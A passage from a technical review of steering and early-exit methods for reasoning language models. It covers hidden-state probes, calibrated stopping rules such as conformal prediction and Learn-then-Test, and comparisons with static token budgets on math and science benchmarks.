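A constant α applies the same push whether or not the model has finished the necessary work. *Adaptive Overclocking* varies α in two ways. A second language model rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, which sets the starting α at 50, 30 or 10. α then rises by up to 40 when the model's confidence in its next token is high and falls back when it is low. On MATH-500 with 1,024 tokens, Qwen-32B solved 102 problems this way, compared with 95 at a constant α = 100 and 75 without steering. It solved 79 without the confidence adjustment, so most of the gain over no steering depended on that adjustment. The method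 still steers along the thinking progress vector, but neither the difficulty rating nor the next-token confidence measures progress.

Jayabahu and Adeleke used forced answering to find the earliest point in the model's reasoning at which its answer was right. Using 24 problems, they trained the model to reproduce the steered hidden states from that point on. On five sets of new mathematics problems, the trained model reasoned 20% to 24% less, and its accuracy changed by −2.0 to +2.7 percentage points. The reduction tended to be larger on problems where a larger share of the original model's trace came after the first correct forced answer (correlation 0.70). Only the training requires an answer key.

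Researchers can also use a correctness signal to decide when a model should keep going. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the step-by-step solutions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no separate thinking phase. They used a classifier on hidden states just before the final answer to predict whether the answer would be right. On GSM8K, they inserted a sentence beginning with "Wait" to prompt the model to check its work. Doing this for every problem reduced accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, but doing it only for the 12% of problems the classifier flagged as likely failures reduced accuracy by 0.7 points.

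Steering away from the end of the solution did slightly better, raising accuracy by 0.76 points when applied only to flagged problems and by 0.45 points when applied to all of them. The classifier therefore mostly prevented harm. Prompting another step on flagged problems corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions but made 14 correct ones wrong.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Steering*, a different team from the one behind *SyncThink*, let a correctness signal choose the direction as well as the moment. They worked with two Open-Reasoner models. For the 7-billion-parameter one, a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses hidden states using a set of learned features) turns each layer-20 hidden state into a list **z** of ten numbers. They trained a small transformer *R* to predict from these lists whether a trace would end in a right answer. During reasoning, they move **z**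 in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of success:

**z** ← **z** + α ∇*R*(**z**) / ‖∇*R*(**z**)‖

They translate the change in **z** back into a change in the hidden state. The direction therefore depends on the current state, unlike the fixed thinking progress vector. A gate permits the change only if the predicted chance of success is low or the model was unsure of its previous token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy in percent was:

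| Test set | No steering | Steering at every token | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.3 | 30.8 | 39.4 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| IneqMath (inequalities) | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Gated steering did best on every set, although a 10-point gain on either AIME set is only three problems. Across 398 paired traces, steering turned about 69 (17.3%) from wrong to right and about 31 (7.8%) from right to wrong, a split too uneven to be likely by chance.

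This experiment also lacks a control that uses a random direction with the same gate and the same size of change. Li and colleagues always let the model pick its most likely next token, so even an arbitrary change could move it off a bad reasoning path. They also trained *R* on whole sequences but apply it to one hidden state at a time, so its only information about the earlier reasoning is what that state contains.

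The method did not make traces shorter. Average length was 2,595 tokens without steering and 2,596 with it, and each problem took 1.35 times as long because of the extra computation.

### Disturbing the model to test its answer

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, use an intervention only as a test. Once the model has stated an answer, they briefly switch off selected parts of its late feed-forward layers and measure whether it becomes more likely to stop. If the increase is large enough, they return the stated answer. Otherwise, the model continues as if nothing had been switched off.

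They chose the parts in advance by switching off individual feed-forward units in other traces. They kept units whose removal made the model more inclined to stop after a correct answer, and excluded any whose removal made it worse at completing answers. For Qwen3-8B, this left 256 units in the last eight layers. The inclination to stop is the stop margin:

*m* = score of the end-of-thinking token − highest score of any other token

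They compute it without a disturbance (*m*₀), with the selected units off (*m*ₛ), and with each of two equally large random sets off (*m*₁ and *m*₂). On mathematics problems, they stop at once if *m*₀ is at least zero. Otherwise, they stop only if both of these conditions hold:

*m*ₛ − max(*m*₁, *m*₂) ≥ 6  and  max(|*m*₁ − *m*₀|, |*m*₂ − *m*₀|) ≤ 0.75

Suppose *m*₀ is −9, the random sets give −9.3 and −8.8, and the selected set gives −2. The first quantity is 6.8 and the second is 0.3, so the rule accepts the answer, even though the model is still more likely to continue than to stop. The second condition rejects states in which almost any disturbance changes the margin.

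Qi and Jiang tested the rule on 512 traces from 256 MATH problems, using a Qwen3-8B model with about 30% of its weights removed. The test triggered 86 early stops, all with correct answers, including six on traces that would otherwise have ended wrongly. This reduced reasoning tokens by 2.60% after accounting for the tests' overhead. The saving disappeared when another random set of units replaced the selected ones, so the result depends on which units are switched off.

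In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Qi and Jiang used Qwen3-1.7B and set stricter conditions for accepting an answer, including that the model had stated the same option at least twice. The saving over 2,048 traces was 1.145%. Of the 190 accepted answers, 71 were wrong, and the response to the disturbance predicted correctness at about chance level (AUROC 0.502).

Yet stopping changed whether the outcome was right in only five of those 190 cases, all from wrong to right. This fits Qi and Jiang's view that the rule detects whether the model has settled on an answer, not whether that answer is correct. But the repeated answers may account for much of that stability. Adding the disturbance test to the other conditions lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by only 1.8 percentage points, and the true difference could be zero.

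The thresholds also needed repeated adjustment. An earlier version accepted a single solution when the problem asked for all of them, so Qi and Jiang added a check on the form of the answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version spoiled a correct trace, and a revision spoiled three in the next test. A version with a stricter limit on the response to random disturbances then passed a test on 256 new problems.

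Qi and Jiang's attempts to change the model permanently were less successful. In one experiment, changing which weights were removed from the model at first saved 173 tokens per problem. In a larger repeat, the saving was 18 tokens, with an interval from −61 to 98, and the selected changes did no better than random ones. Qi and Jiang suggest that units that prolong needless checking at one point may support useful reasoning at another. If so, this would also be a problem for adding the same progress vector at every token.

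## How are the signals turned into a decision to stop?

Early-exit methods use a probe to score the reasoning as the model writes it, and apply a rule to the scores to determine whether to stop. They control only when the trace ends and don't change the model's hidden states or its choice of words.

### The general procedure

An early-exit method has four parts:

1. It picks the points at which to check, such as the end of every sentence.
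2. At each of these points, it computes a score from the hidden states.
3. It applies a stopping rule. The simplest rule stops as soon as the score passes a threshold.
4. It ends the trace and gets an answer, usually by forced answering.

The scores in the following example are invented. The right answer to a problem is 24, and the model would end its trace by itself after 2,600 tokens. A correctness probe scores each intermediate answer:

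| Tokens written | Answer in the trace | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 18 | 0.62 |
| 1,300 | 24 | 0.88 |
| 1,900 | 24 | 0.79 |
| 2,400 | 24 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the method stops after 1,300 tokens and returns 24, which saves half the trace. A threshold of 0.6 would stop it at 900 tokens with the wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.95 would save only 200 tokens. If the method instead compares the average of the last two scores with 0.85, it stops at 2,400 tokens, because the averages are 0.49, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88.

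### How published methods differ

Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, check only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". Other methods check at different points and train their probes on different labels:

| Method | Checks at | Score estimates whether | Stops when | Answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | each intermediate answer | that answer is right | score passes a threshold | the intermediate answer |
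| Boppana and colleagues | any point in the trace | the model will choose A, B, C or D | one option's probability passes a threshold | the probe's prediction |
| Datta and colleagues | each sentence | the forced answer already matches the final one | score passes a threshold | forced answering |
| Akgül and colleagues | three cue words | the forced answer is right | score passes a calibrated threshold | forced answering |
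| Nagle and colleagues | every token | the final answer has appeared in the trace | most of the last ten predictions are yes | the model's response |
| Wu and colleagues | each passage containing "wait" or "but" | the forced answer is right, or matches the final one | ten-step average passes a calibrated threshold | forced answering |

Zhang and colleagues applied their rule to finished traces, in which Gemini had already found the intermediate answers. A live system would need its own way to detect when the model has just stated an answer. Cue words avoid this problem because a program can detect them immediately, but a model that rarely writes them has few chances to stop.

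The label a probe is trained on determines what happens on questions the model can't solve. A perfect correctness probe would never stop on them, so the model would use its whole budget. A probe trained to predict the model's own final answer can stop on them, but it will also accept wrong answers. Nagle and colleagues wait until the final answer appears in the text, whereas Datta and colleagues' gate can stop earlier if the model would already give that answer when forced to respond.

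Boppana and colleagues return the option the probe predicts, which requires no further computation by the model but does require a fixed list of options. Wu and colleagues instead ask the model for an answer. On questions with numeric or multiple-choice answers, they grade only the first 200 characters of the response to exclude further reasoning.

The probes also differ in how much computation they add. Datta and colleagues apply a linear probe to one hidden state per sentence. Nagle and colleagues run an extra transformer layer on every token, starting from a copy of the model's own last layer. The extra layer slowed Qwen3-8B from 151.5 to 135.2 tokens per second on MATH-500 problems, but the shorter traces cut the average time per problem from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. Yang and colleagues' method, SpecExit, gets its scores from the small draft model that speculative decoding already runs.

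### Reported savings

The main results from each study are:

| Method | Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 24% | 88.2%, from 88.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | same | 19% | unchanged at 88.6% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | 97% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 50% | 97% of the original |
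| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice and numeric | about 500 per question | less than 2% lower |
| Akgül and colleagues | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 22% | 90.8%, from 91.0% |
| Akgül and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 60% | 70.2%, from 68.0% |
| Nagle and colleagues | four Qwen3 and Ministral models, four test sets | 14% to 55% | varies by model and test |
| Wu and colleagues | three models, questions like the training data | up to 60% | about the same |
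| Wu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, other test sets | up to 20% | about the same or better |

The table can't rank the methods, because the models, questions and permitted losses of accuracy all differ.

Boppana and colleagues used a threshold of 95% on MMLU and 80% on GPQA. A model with 90% accuracy would drop to about 87% if it kept 97% of its original accuracy. Their abstract gives different savings, 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy, and the paper does not explain the difference. A lower threshold on MMLU and a higher one on GPQA could produce these figures. The figures in the table are easier to interpret because each comes with a threshold and an accuracy.

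Datta and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as their probe saved more tokens. On numeric problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. They compared the probe only with a random gate, which draws a number between 0 and 1 after every sentence and stops if the number exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.98, this gate has an 18% chance of stopping within the first ten sentences, so it is easy to beat. One probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as separate probes for each task, but it was tested only on tasks it had been trained on, so the result does not show that it would work on new ones.

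Nagle and colleagues tested probes on kinds of tasks they were not trained on. A probe trained only on programming problems shortened GPQA traces by just 4%, though accuracy was higher than with a probe trained on science questions. Their main results come from a probe trained on mathematics, science and programming together.

Some of the accuracy gains that Akgül and colleagues report may come from a weak baseline. They capped traces at 13,000 tokens and, in their main experiments, had the model always pick its most likely next token, which they suggest can keep it reasoning needlessly. When the model sampled tokens with some randomness, early exit mostly preserved accuracy instead of raising it. Their largest saving also came from a weak baseline. Without early exit, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B used an average of 12,965 tokens per GSM8K problem and often reached the cap without answering. Early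 exit reduced this to 1,046 tokens and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 85.5%.

### Why a calibrated score is not enough

Zhang and colleagues apply a threshold directly to their probe's scores because the scores are well calibrated. But calibration is an average over all checks, and a stopping rule uses only the first high score in each trace, where accuracy can be much lower than the score indicates.

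Suppose a model works on 100 problems and a probe checks each trace ten times. In 50 traces, the current answer is right at every check. In the other 50, it is wrong at every check, and the model corrects it only after the last one. The probe gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and a score of 0.1 to the rest. Its errors at different checks are independent. The probe is perfectly calibrated, because 450 of the 500 answers that score 0.9 are right, as are 50 of the 500 that score 0.1.

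Now suppose each trace stops at its first score of 0.9. Nearly all the traces with right answers stop, and they return those answers. But each of the others has ten chances to receive a mistaken 0.9, so the probability that it stops too early is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

About 33 traces therefore stop with a wrong answer. Only about 60% of the accepted answers are right, and the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. This happens because the probe is checked repeatedly, and a single overestimate is enough to end a trace.

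The size of the effect depends on how the probe's errors are related. If the probe gave each trace the same score at all ten checks, 90% of the accepted answers would be right. If its errors were independent, requiring two scores of 0.9 in a row would reduce the wrong stops from 33 to about 4. The ten-token vote of Nagle and colleagues and the ten-step average of Wu and colleagues also combine scores and may help too, though less so if errors at neighbouring points tend to coincide.

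### A guarantee for each check

Akgül and colleagues choose their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a score into a set of plausible labels. In this case the labels are "safe to stop" and "unsafe to stop", and the score *p* is the probe's estimate that stopping is safe. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect checks with known labels that the probe has not seen in training.
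2. Measure how badly each score fits the true label, using 1 − *p* for safe checks and *p* for unsafe ones.
3. Find a cut-off *q* that about 95% of these misfits do not exceed.
4. At a new check, keep every label whose misfit is at most *q*.

If the new check comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the resulting set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. In the examples Akgül and colleagues give, the model stops only if "safe" is the only label in the set. With *q* = 0.97, a score of 0.84 leaves both labels in the set, so the model continues. A score of 0.99 rules out "unsafe", so it stops.

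The formula in the paper describes a different rule. It computes the cut-off *q* from safe checks alone and stops whenever 1 − *p* is at most *q*. At a confidence setting of 95%, this rule would stop at about 95% of the checks where stopping is safe. It therefore limits missed chances to stop, whereas the paper claims it limits wrong exits. Under this formula, a higher confidence setting would produce more exits, but in the reported results it produces fewer, so the experiments probably used the rule from the printed examples.

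Even with that rule, more than 5% of exits can be wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 checks are unsafe, and the set misses the true label at 50 checks, as a 95% guarantee allows. If all 50 are unsafe checks that the rule accepts, and it also accepts 90 safe ones, then 50 of the 140 exits (36%) are wrong. The guarantee also applies to only one check at a time, so the risk of stopping too early grows with the number of unsafe checks in a trace.

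For QwQ-32B, the same confidence setting affected accuracy differently across benchmarks. At a setting of 80%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.4% on GSM8K, and the model solved 15 of 30 AIME problems instead of 21. Accuracy did not fall on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Akgül and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on MATH problems and reused them on the other benchmarks, and they acknowledge that this can weaken the guarantee.

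### Testing the complete stopping rule

Testing the complete rule on whole traces avoids the problem of repeated checks. Wu and colleagues do this, calibrating the decision to stop instead of the probe's scores. They use Learn-then-Test, a general method for choosing settings such as thresholds, which tests candidate decision rules one by one. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) distinguishes it from conformal prediction, which controls how often a set contains the right label, and from conformal risk control, which limits an average loss.

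The user chooses a maximum error rate ε and an acceptable probability δ that the method will break this limit. The steps are then:

1. Fix the probe and the stopping rule, and list possible thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Apply the strictest threshold to *n* held-out questions, and count the questions on which the rule stops with an unacceptable answer.
3. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were ε:

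   *p* = P( Binomial(*n*, ε) ≤ number of errors )

4. If *p* is at most δ, accept the threshold and test the next one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold accepted.

Each question contributes one result, taken at the point where the rule stops, so the count already includes the effect of the probe's earlier checks of the trace.

For example, take 100 held-out questions, ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, with invented error counts:

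| Threshold | Errors in 100 questions | *p* | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0003 | yes |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.008 | yes |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.024 | yes |
| 0.85 | 7 | 0.206 | no |

The method uses a threshold of 0.90 rather than 0.85. Although 0.85 produced only 7% errors, a rule with a true error rate of 10% would do that well about a fifth of the time. Testing several thresholds does not raise the risk of a false guarantee above δ, because the procedure can accept a threshold that breaks the limit only if it first accepts the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ.

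Wu and colleagues appear to use the same value for ε and δ, which they vary from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.5, the guarantee would be weak even if the procedure were sound. One sentence in the paper also states the test backwards, but the paper's numbered steps match those above.

Whether a stopping rule can meet an error limit depends on how errors are defined. If an error means a wrong answer, a model that gets 30% of questions wrong with full traces cannot reach a 10% error rate just by stopping later. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained a probe to predict whether the forced answer matches the one from the full trace. If an error means a mismatch between these two answers, letting every trace finish produces no errors, and calibration needs no answer key.

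The probes were trained on 500 mathematics and science questions, calibrated on 450 and tested on 50. The correctness probe exceeded its error limits, as expected, because the test included questions the models could not solve. The matching probe mostly stayed within its limits, both on this test and on AIME, GPQA and MATH-500. On the 50-question test, however, one answer changes the measured error rate by 2 percentage points.

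### Limiting wrong exits and giving up on hopeless questions

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, also measure errors at the point where the rule stops. For each threshold, they calculate the share of validation questions on which the rule stops with a wrong answer, then add a margin that depends on the number of questions. They keep the thresholds for which this adjusted rate is at most ε. If several qualify, they pick the one that wastes the least reasoning after the first right answer. The aim is the same kind of guarantee that Learn-then-Test gives:

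P( true risk ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The risk here is the share of all questions on which the rule stops early with a wrong answer. Questions on which the rule never stops count toward the total, but wrong answers to them do not add to the risk. If the rule stops on 100 of 1,000 questions and 40 of those answers are wrong, the risk is 4%, although 40% of the early answers are wrong. A user who wants to trust each early answer would need a limit on the share of early answers that are wrong.

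The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems. They chose thresholds using 50 problems and measured the risk on the rest, repeating this for 40 random splits. The measured risk consistently stayed below the limit with the added margin but exceeded it in many runs without the margin, because a threshold can look safe by luck on 50 problems.

The same procedure can choose between signals. For Qwen3-8B, the candidates were two measures based on the model's token probabilities, a plain token count, and a probe like the one Zhang and colleagues built. The procedure consistently chose the probe, which had the advantage of being trained on AIME problems, the same kind of question as in the test.

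Wang and colleagues also add a lower threshold, which ends a trace if confidence is not rising fast enough. The required confidence grows with the number of tokens written, ω:

λ₋(ω) = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + exp(−*c*(ω − *sB*)))

Here *B* is the token budget, *l* and *u* are the threshold's lower and upper limits, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets how late. With *B* = 10,000, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.5, the required confidence is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.3 could continue at 2,000 tokens but would end before 5,000.

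Error for the lower threshold is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have answered correctly. Giving up just before the model settles on a right answer therefore counts as a large error, and giving up on a question the model would never get right counts as no error. To test when the lower threshold helps, the researchers mixed questions that Qwen3-8B could and could not solve in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. The lower threshold added little at 3:1. With more unsolvable questions, it saved many tokens at similar accuracy, because traces on those questions rarely became confident enough to pass the upper threshold.

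### What the bounds assume

The mathematical guarantee requires validation questions that resemble the ones the system will later receive. It does not cover changes in subject, difficulty, model or sampling settings, so the limits may fail after such a change. Wang and colleagues tested some of these changes and found that the limits still held when the validation and test questions came from different sets, AIME and GPQA. Choosing thresholds on short traces and using them on long ones caused more trouble, mainly for the lower threshold, because its schedule depends on trace length.

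The method of Wang and colleagues also assumes that raising the upper threshold never increases the risk. This can fail when further reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a trace reaches a right answer with a score of 0.86, then switches to a wrong one with a score of 0.96. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would make the method accept the wrong answer instead of the right one. If this happened often enough, the stricter threshold would be riskier. Learn-then-Test's guarantee does not depend on this assumption, although it may choose an overly strict threshold if risk rises and falls along the list of thresholds it tests.

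Choosing between signals on the same validation questions can weaken the guarantee further. If each of four signals has a probability δ of exceeding its limit, the chosen signal could exceed its limit with a probability as high as 4δ, unless the margin accounts for the choice.

Low error limits also require many labelled questions. Under the test in the worked example, certifying an error rate below 5% with δ = 0.05 takes at least 59 questions, even if the rule makes no errors. Certifying a rate below 1% takes at least 299.

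Finally, the bound applies to the average over all questions. A risk of 5% could mean 1.25% on the easiest four fifths and 20% on the hardest fifth. Someone who mostly asks hard questions would then face a risk close to 20%.

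## Does stopping on hidden states beat simpler rules?

Most of the early-exit savings in the last section are measured against a model that finishes its trace. This comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a static budget, which cuts every trace after the same number of tokens. A static budget also saves tokens and needs no probe.

Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with a static budget on Qwen3-32B. On GSM8K, the learned rule saved 50.6% of the tokens and the static budget 33.6%. On MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved 19.2% and the static budget 33.4%. The learned rule did worse than the static budget on MMLU-Pro, but it would look useful on both datasets if compared only with full reasoning.

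The other main alternatives are rules based on forced answers. These rules make the model answer at several points in the trace and stop when the model gives the answer a high probability, when its uncertainty about the answer's tokens (their entropy) is low, or when the same answer appears several times in a row. They need the model's text and token probabilities but not its hidden states.

### The same risk limit for every rule

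A fair comparison holds all the rules to the same limit on lost answers. Dong and colleagues count a question as lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and early exit does not:

*risk* = P(full reasoning right and early exit wrong)

Suppose full reasoning solves 80 of 100 questions, and early exit solves 77 of those 80 plus one of the other 20. The risk is 3%, because early exit misses three of the 100 questions that full reasoning solves. Accuracy drops by two points, from 80% to 78%, and it can never drop by more than the risk. Cutting a trace short adds no risk if full reasoning would have ended in a wrong answer.

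The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and question set. For each type of rule, they used Learn-then-Test to find the setting that used the fewest tokens while keeping risk to at most 5%, at 95% confidence. Their learned rule, LearnStop, forces the model to answer at up to 14 points in a trace. A logistic regression then estimates whether stopping is safe, using eight features such as the number of tokens so far, the probability of the forced answer and how often that answer has repeated. The table gives the percentage of tokens saved for some of the combinations. The "single signal" column is for a rule based on one property of the forced answer, chosen from four candidates.

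| Model and questions | Static budget | Single signal | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6 | 38.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 25.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 22.9 | 9.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 4.7 | 6.1 | 19.2 |
| Average of all 15 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 22.7 |

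On average, LearnStop saves only about two percentage points more than the static budget. The single signals save less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later have corrected, so keeping the risk below 5% requires a strict threshold, which stops few traces early.

The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro partly because the models get 18% to 41% of those questions wrong even with full reasoning. It cuts every long trace on these questions without losing a correct answer, which accounts for 12 to 20 percentage points of its saving. Wrong answers are also common on GPQA-Diamond, but some right answers there come very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually solve, the forced answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, so a safe budget has to be long.

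The training label also matters. When Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier to predict whether the forced answer was right, instead of whether stopping was safe, its savings fell by 4 to 10 points on mathematics with the Qwen3 models, and from 23.9% to 7.6% on MMLU-Pro with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The correctness label did better in three combinations, but the overall pattern suggests that a correctness probe like Zhang and colleagues' is at a disadvantage under this measure.

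### A hidden-state rule in the same comparison

HiddenStop, also from Dong and colleagues, replaces the eight features with the hidden state of the last token at each of the 14 points. The researchers compress this vector to 64 numbers and apply a logistic regression with the same safe-to-stop label. HiddenStop forces an answer only when it stops. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on two question sets:

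| Questions | AUROC of HiddenStop's probe | Saved by HiddenStop | Saved by static budget | Saved by LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.69 | 14.1% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 18.9% | 31.1% | 26.0% |

HiddenStop matches the static budget on MATH-500 and falls well behind it on MMLU-Pro, though the MMLU-Pro gap is uncertain. Across 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, that gap mostly ranged from 23.8 points in favour of the static budget to 1.3 points in favour of HiddenStop. Using hidden states from other layers or adding the token count changed little, and no version saved more than 16.6% on MATH-500 or 22.0% on MMLU-Pro.

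HiddenStop's probe is weak, with an AUROC of 0.69. Zhang and colleagues reached 0.84 on MATH with a different model, but they read the hidden state just after an intermediate answer, while HiddenStop reads it at fixed token counts, often in the middle of a step. Part of HiddenStop's score may also come only from how far along the trace is, since stopping is usually safer late in a trace.

### When forced answers cost more

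These savings assume that the server stores its computation for the question and the trace so far, so that a forced answer requires generating only a few extra tokens. Otherwise, the server has to reprocess the question and the partial trace for each forced answer, and again whenever the model resumes reasoning.

Suppose the question in the ages problem from the first section takes 60 tokens, and LearnStop forces an answer after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens of reasoning, then stops. The model writes 768 tokens of reasoning and 28 tokens of forced answers, a total of 796, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. If the server doesn't store earlier computation, it also has to reprocess 3,988 tokens for the six forced answers and five resumptions. If reprocessing a token takes a quarter of the compute of writing one, this adds the equivalent of 997 written tokens. The total is then 1,793,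 far more than for full reasoning. A hidden-state rule that stops at the same point forces only one answer and uses the equivalent of about 980 written tokens.

At this overhead per check, LearnStop with 14 checks saves nothing on either question set. HiddenStop saves 9.5% on MATH-500, slightly more than the static budget's 7.1%, but on MMLU-Pro it saves 14.7%, compared with the static budget's 22.5%. LearnStop can reduce its overhead by checking less often, but on MATH-500 it would save less than the static budget even with two checks per trace.

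However, few people who could use HiddenStop would pay this much. The quarter rate is typical for input tokens on commercial services, which don't usually give access to hidden states. A self-hosted server processes existing text much faster than it writes new text. When Dong and colleagues switched off stored computation on their server, LearnStop's time per written token was only 4% higher than full reasoning's on MATH-500 and 2% higher on MMLU-Pro.

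Long forced answers are a more practical problem. LearnStop's forced answers average only 4 to 11 tokens because they end at the first line break. If each one used the maximum of 48 tokens, LearnStop's saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B would fall from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the static budget's 33.1%.

Other studies found that DEER can increase token use or running time. DEER forces an answer at words such as "wait" and stops if the answer's probability is high enough. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning on GPQA-Diamond with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that DEER shortened MATH-500 outputs by 42% but increased the average time from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds.

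### Using a rule on a different task

A stopping rule is safest on the kind of question used to calibrate it. Dong and colleagues calibrated static budgets and LearnStop on one question set and applied them unchanged to another, for 44 pairs of sets. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 pairs. When the rules were calibrated on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the static budget lost 22.6% of the questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%.

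Almost all the failures came from applying rules to a set with longer traces than the one they were calibrated on. On sets with shorter traces, the rules were too cautious, and the static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% for a budget calibrated on the new set. Choosing new thresholds on the new set brought the average risk back under the limit in all 44 pairs.

HiddenStop was not tested for transfer between tasks, so its risk when the task changes is unknown. Zhang and colleagues' probes gave inflated scores on harder problems, which suggests that hidden-state rules can also fail under such a change.

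### An audit of ten methods

Nguyen and colleagues also used their replayed traces to compare the efficiency of ten early-exit methods. Each method could use only the text up to the current point, along with any hidden states or short forced answers it needed. If it stopped, the model wrote a final answer from there. Because all the methods used the same traces, differences between them could not come from chance differences in the reasoning.

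As an upper reference, the researchers used an oracle that knows the right answers. For each question, it picks the smallest of several token budgets that leads to a correct answer. Their efficiency score is approximately

*score* = (*A* − *A*₀) / (*A*ₕ − *A*₀) × min(1, *C*ₕ / *C*)

where *A* is the method's accuracy, *A*₀ the accuracy without reasoning, *A*ₕ the oracle's accuracy, and *C* and *C*ₕ the average numbers of tokens that the method and the oracle use. The first factor is set to zero if the method does worse than no reasoning. Suppose accuracy is 30% without reasoning and 86% for the oracle. A method that reaches 58% gets half of the possible gain, and if it uses twice as many tokens as the oracle, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

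TERMINATOR (Nagle and colleagues) and Thought Calibration (Wu and colleagues) are the two methods of the ten that read hidden states. The table shows accuracy in percent on mathematics and science, with efficiency scores in brackets.

| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | TERMINATOR | Thought Calibration | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7 | 59.0 | 30.2 (0.090) | 49.3 (0.240) | 57.3 (0.401) |
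| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.1 | 82.4 | 45.0 (0.089) | 66.1 (0.216) | 77.3 (0.381) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9 | 80.2 | 57.2 (0.079) | 30.8 (0.019) | 68.6 (0.223) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3 | 82.1 | 63.3 (0.077) | 51.9 (0.042) | 74.0 (0.193) |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7 | 74.9 | 28.6 (0.012) | 55.3 (0.159) | 71.5 (0.331) |

Both hidden-state methods, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration, lose far more accuracy than DEER on every model. On R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR is slightly less accurate than the model with no reasoning. Thought Calibration scores 0.159 there, which is also lower than the 0.177 of Statistical Early Exit, which matched the accuracy of full reasoning on this model.

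The oracle succeeds if any of its budgets leads to a right answer, so it benefits from lucky guesses. These are more likely on questions with few options, and one of the factual test sets has only two possible answers. Lucky guesses inflate the gap between every method and the oracle but don't affect the accuracies in the table.

### Does retraining explain the poor results?

The original results for TERMINATOR were much better. Nagle and colleagues reported that in 14 of 16 combinations of model and test set, no competing method they tested had both shorter reasoning and higher accuracy than TERMINATOR. But the auditors tested different models, so they had to retrain both hidden-state methods, and their training differed from the original.

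Nagle and colleagues trained on mathematics, science and programming, while the auditors used only mathematics problems from MATH and AIME. The labels also seem to differ. The original labels mark where the final answer first appears, while the auditors describe searching for the nearest point from which the model can validly answer, which may come earlier. A probe trained on earlier stopping points would stop earlier, which fits the auditors' finding that most errors by both hidden-state methods came from stopping too soon.

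Retraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because methods the auditors did not retrain also fell short of their published results. Xiang and colleagues have the model rate whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. They report that this shortened Qwen3 models' outputs by 28.9% to 34.9% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. In the audit, a variant of this method with a changed prompt lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 80.2% to 52.9%.

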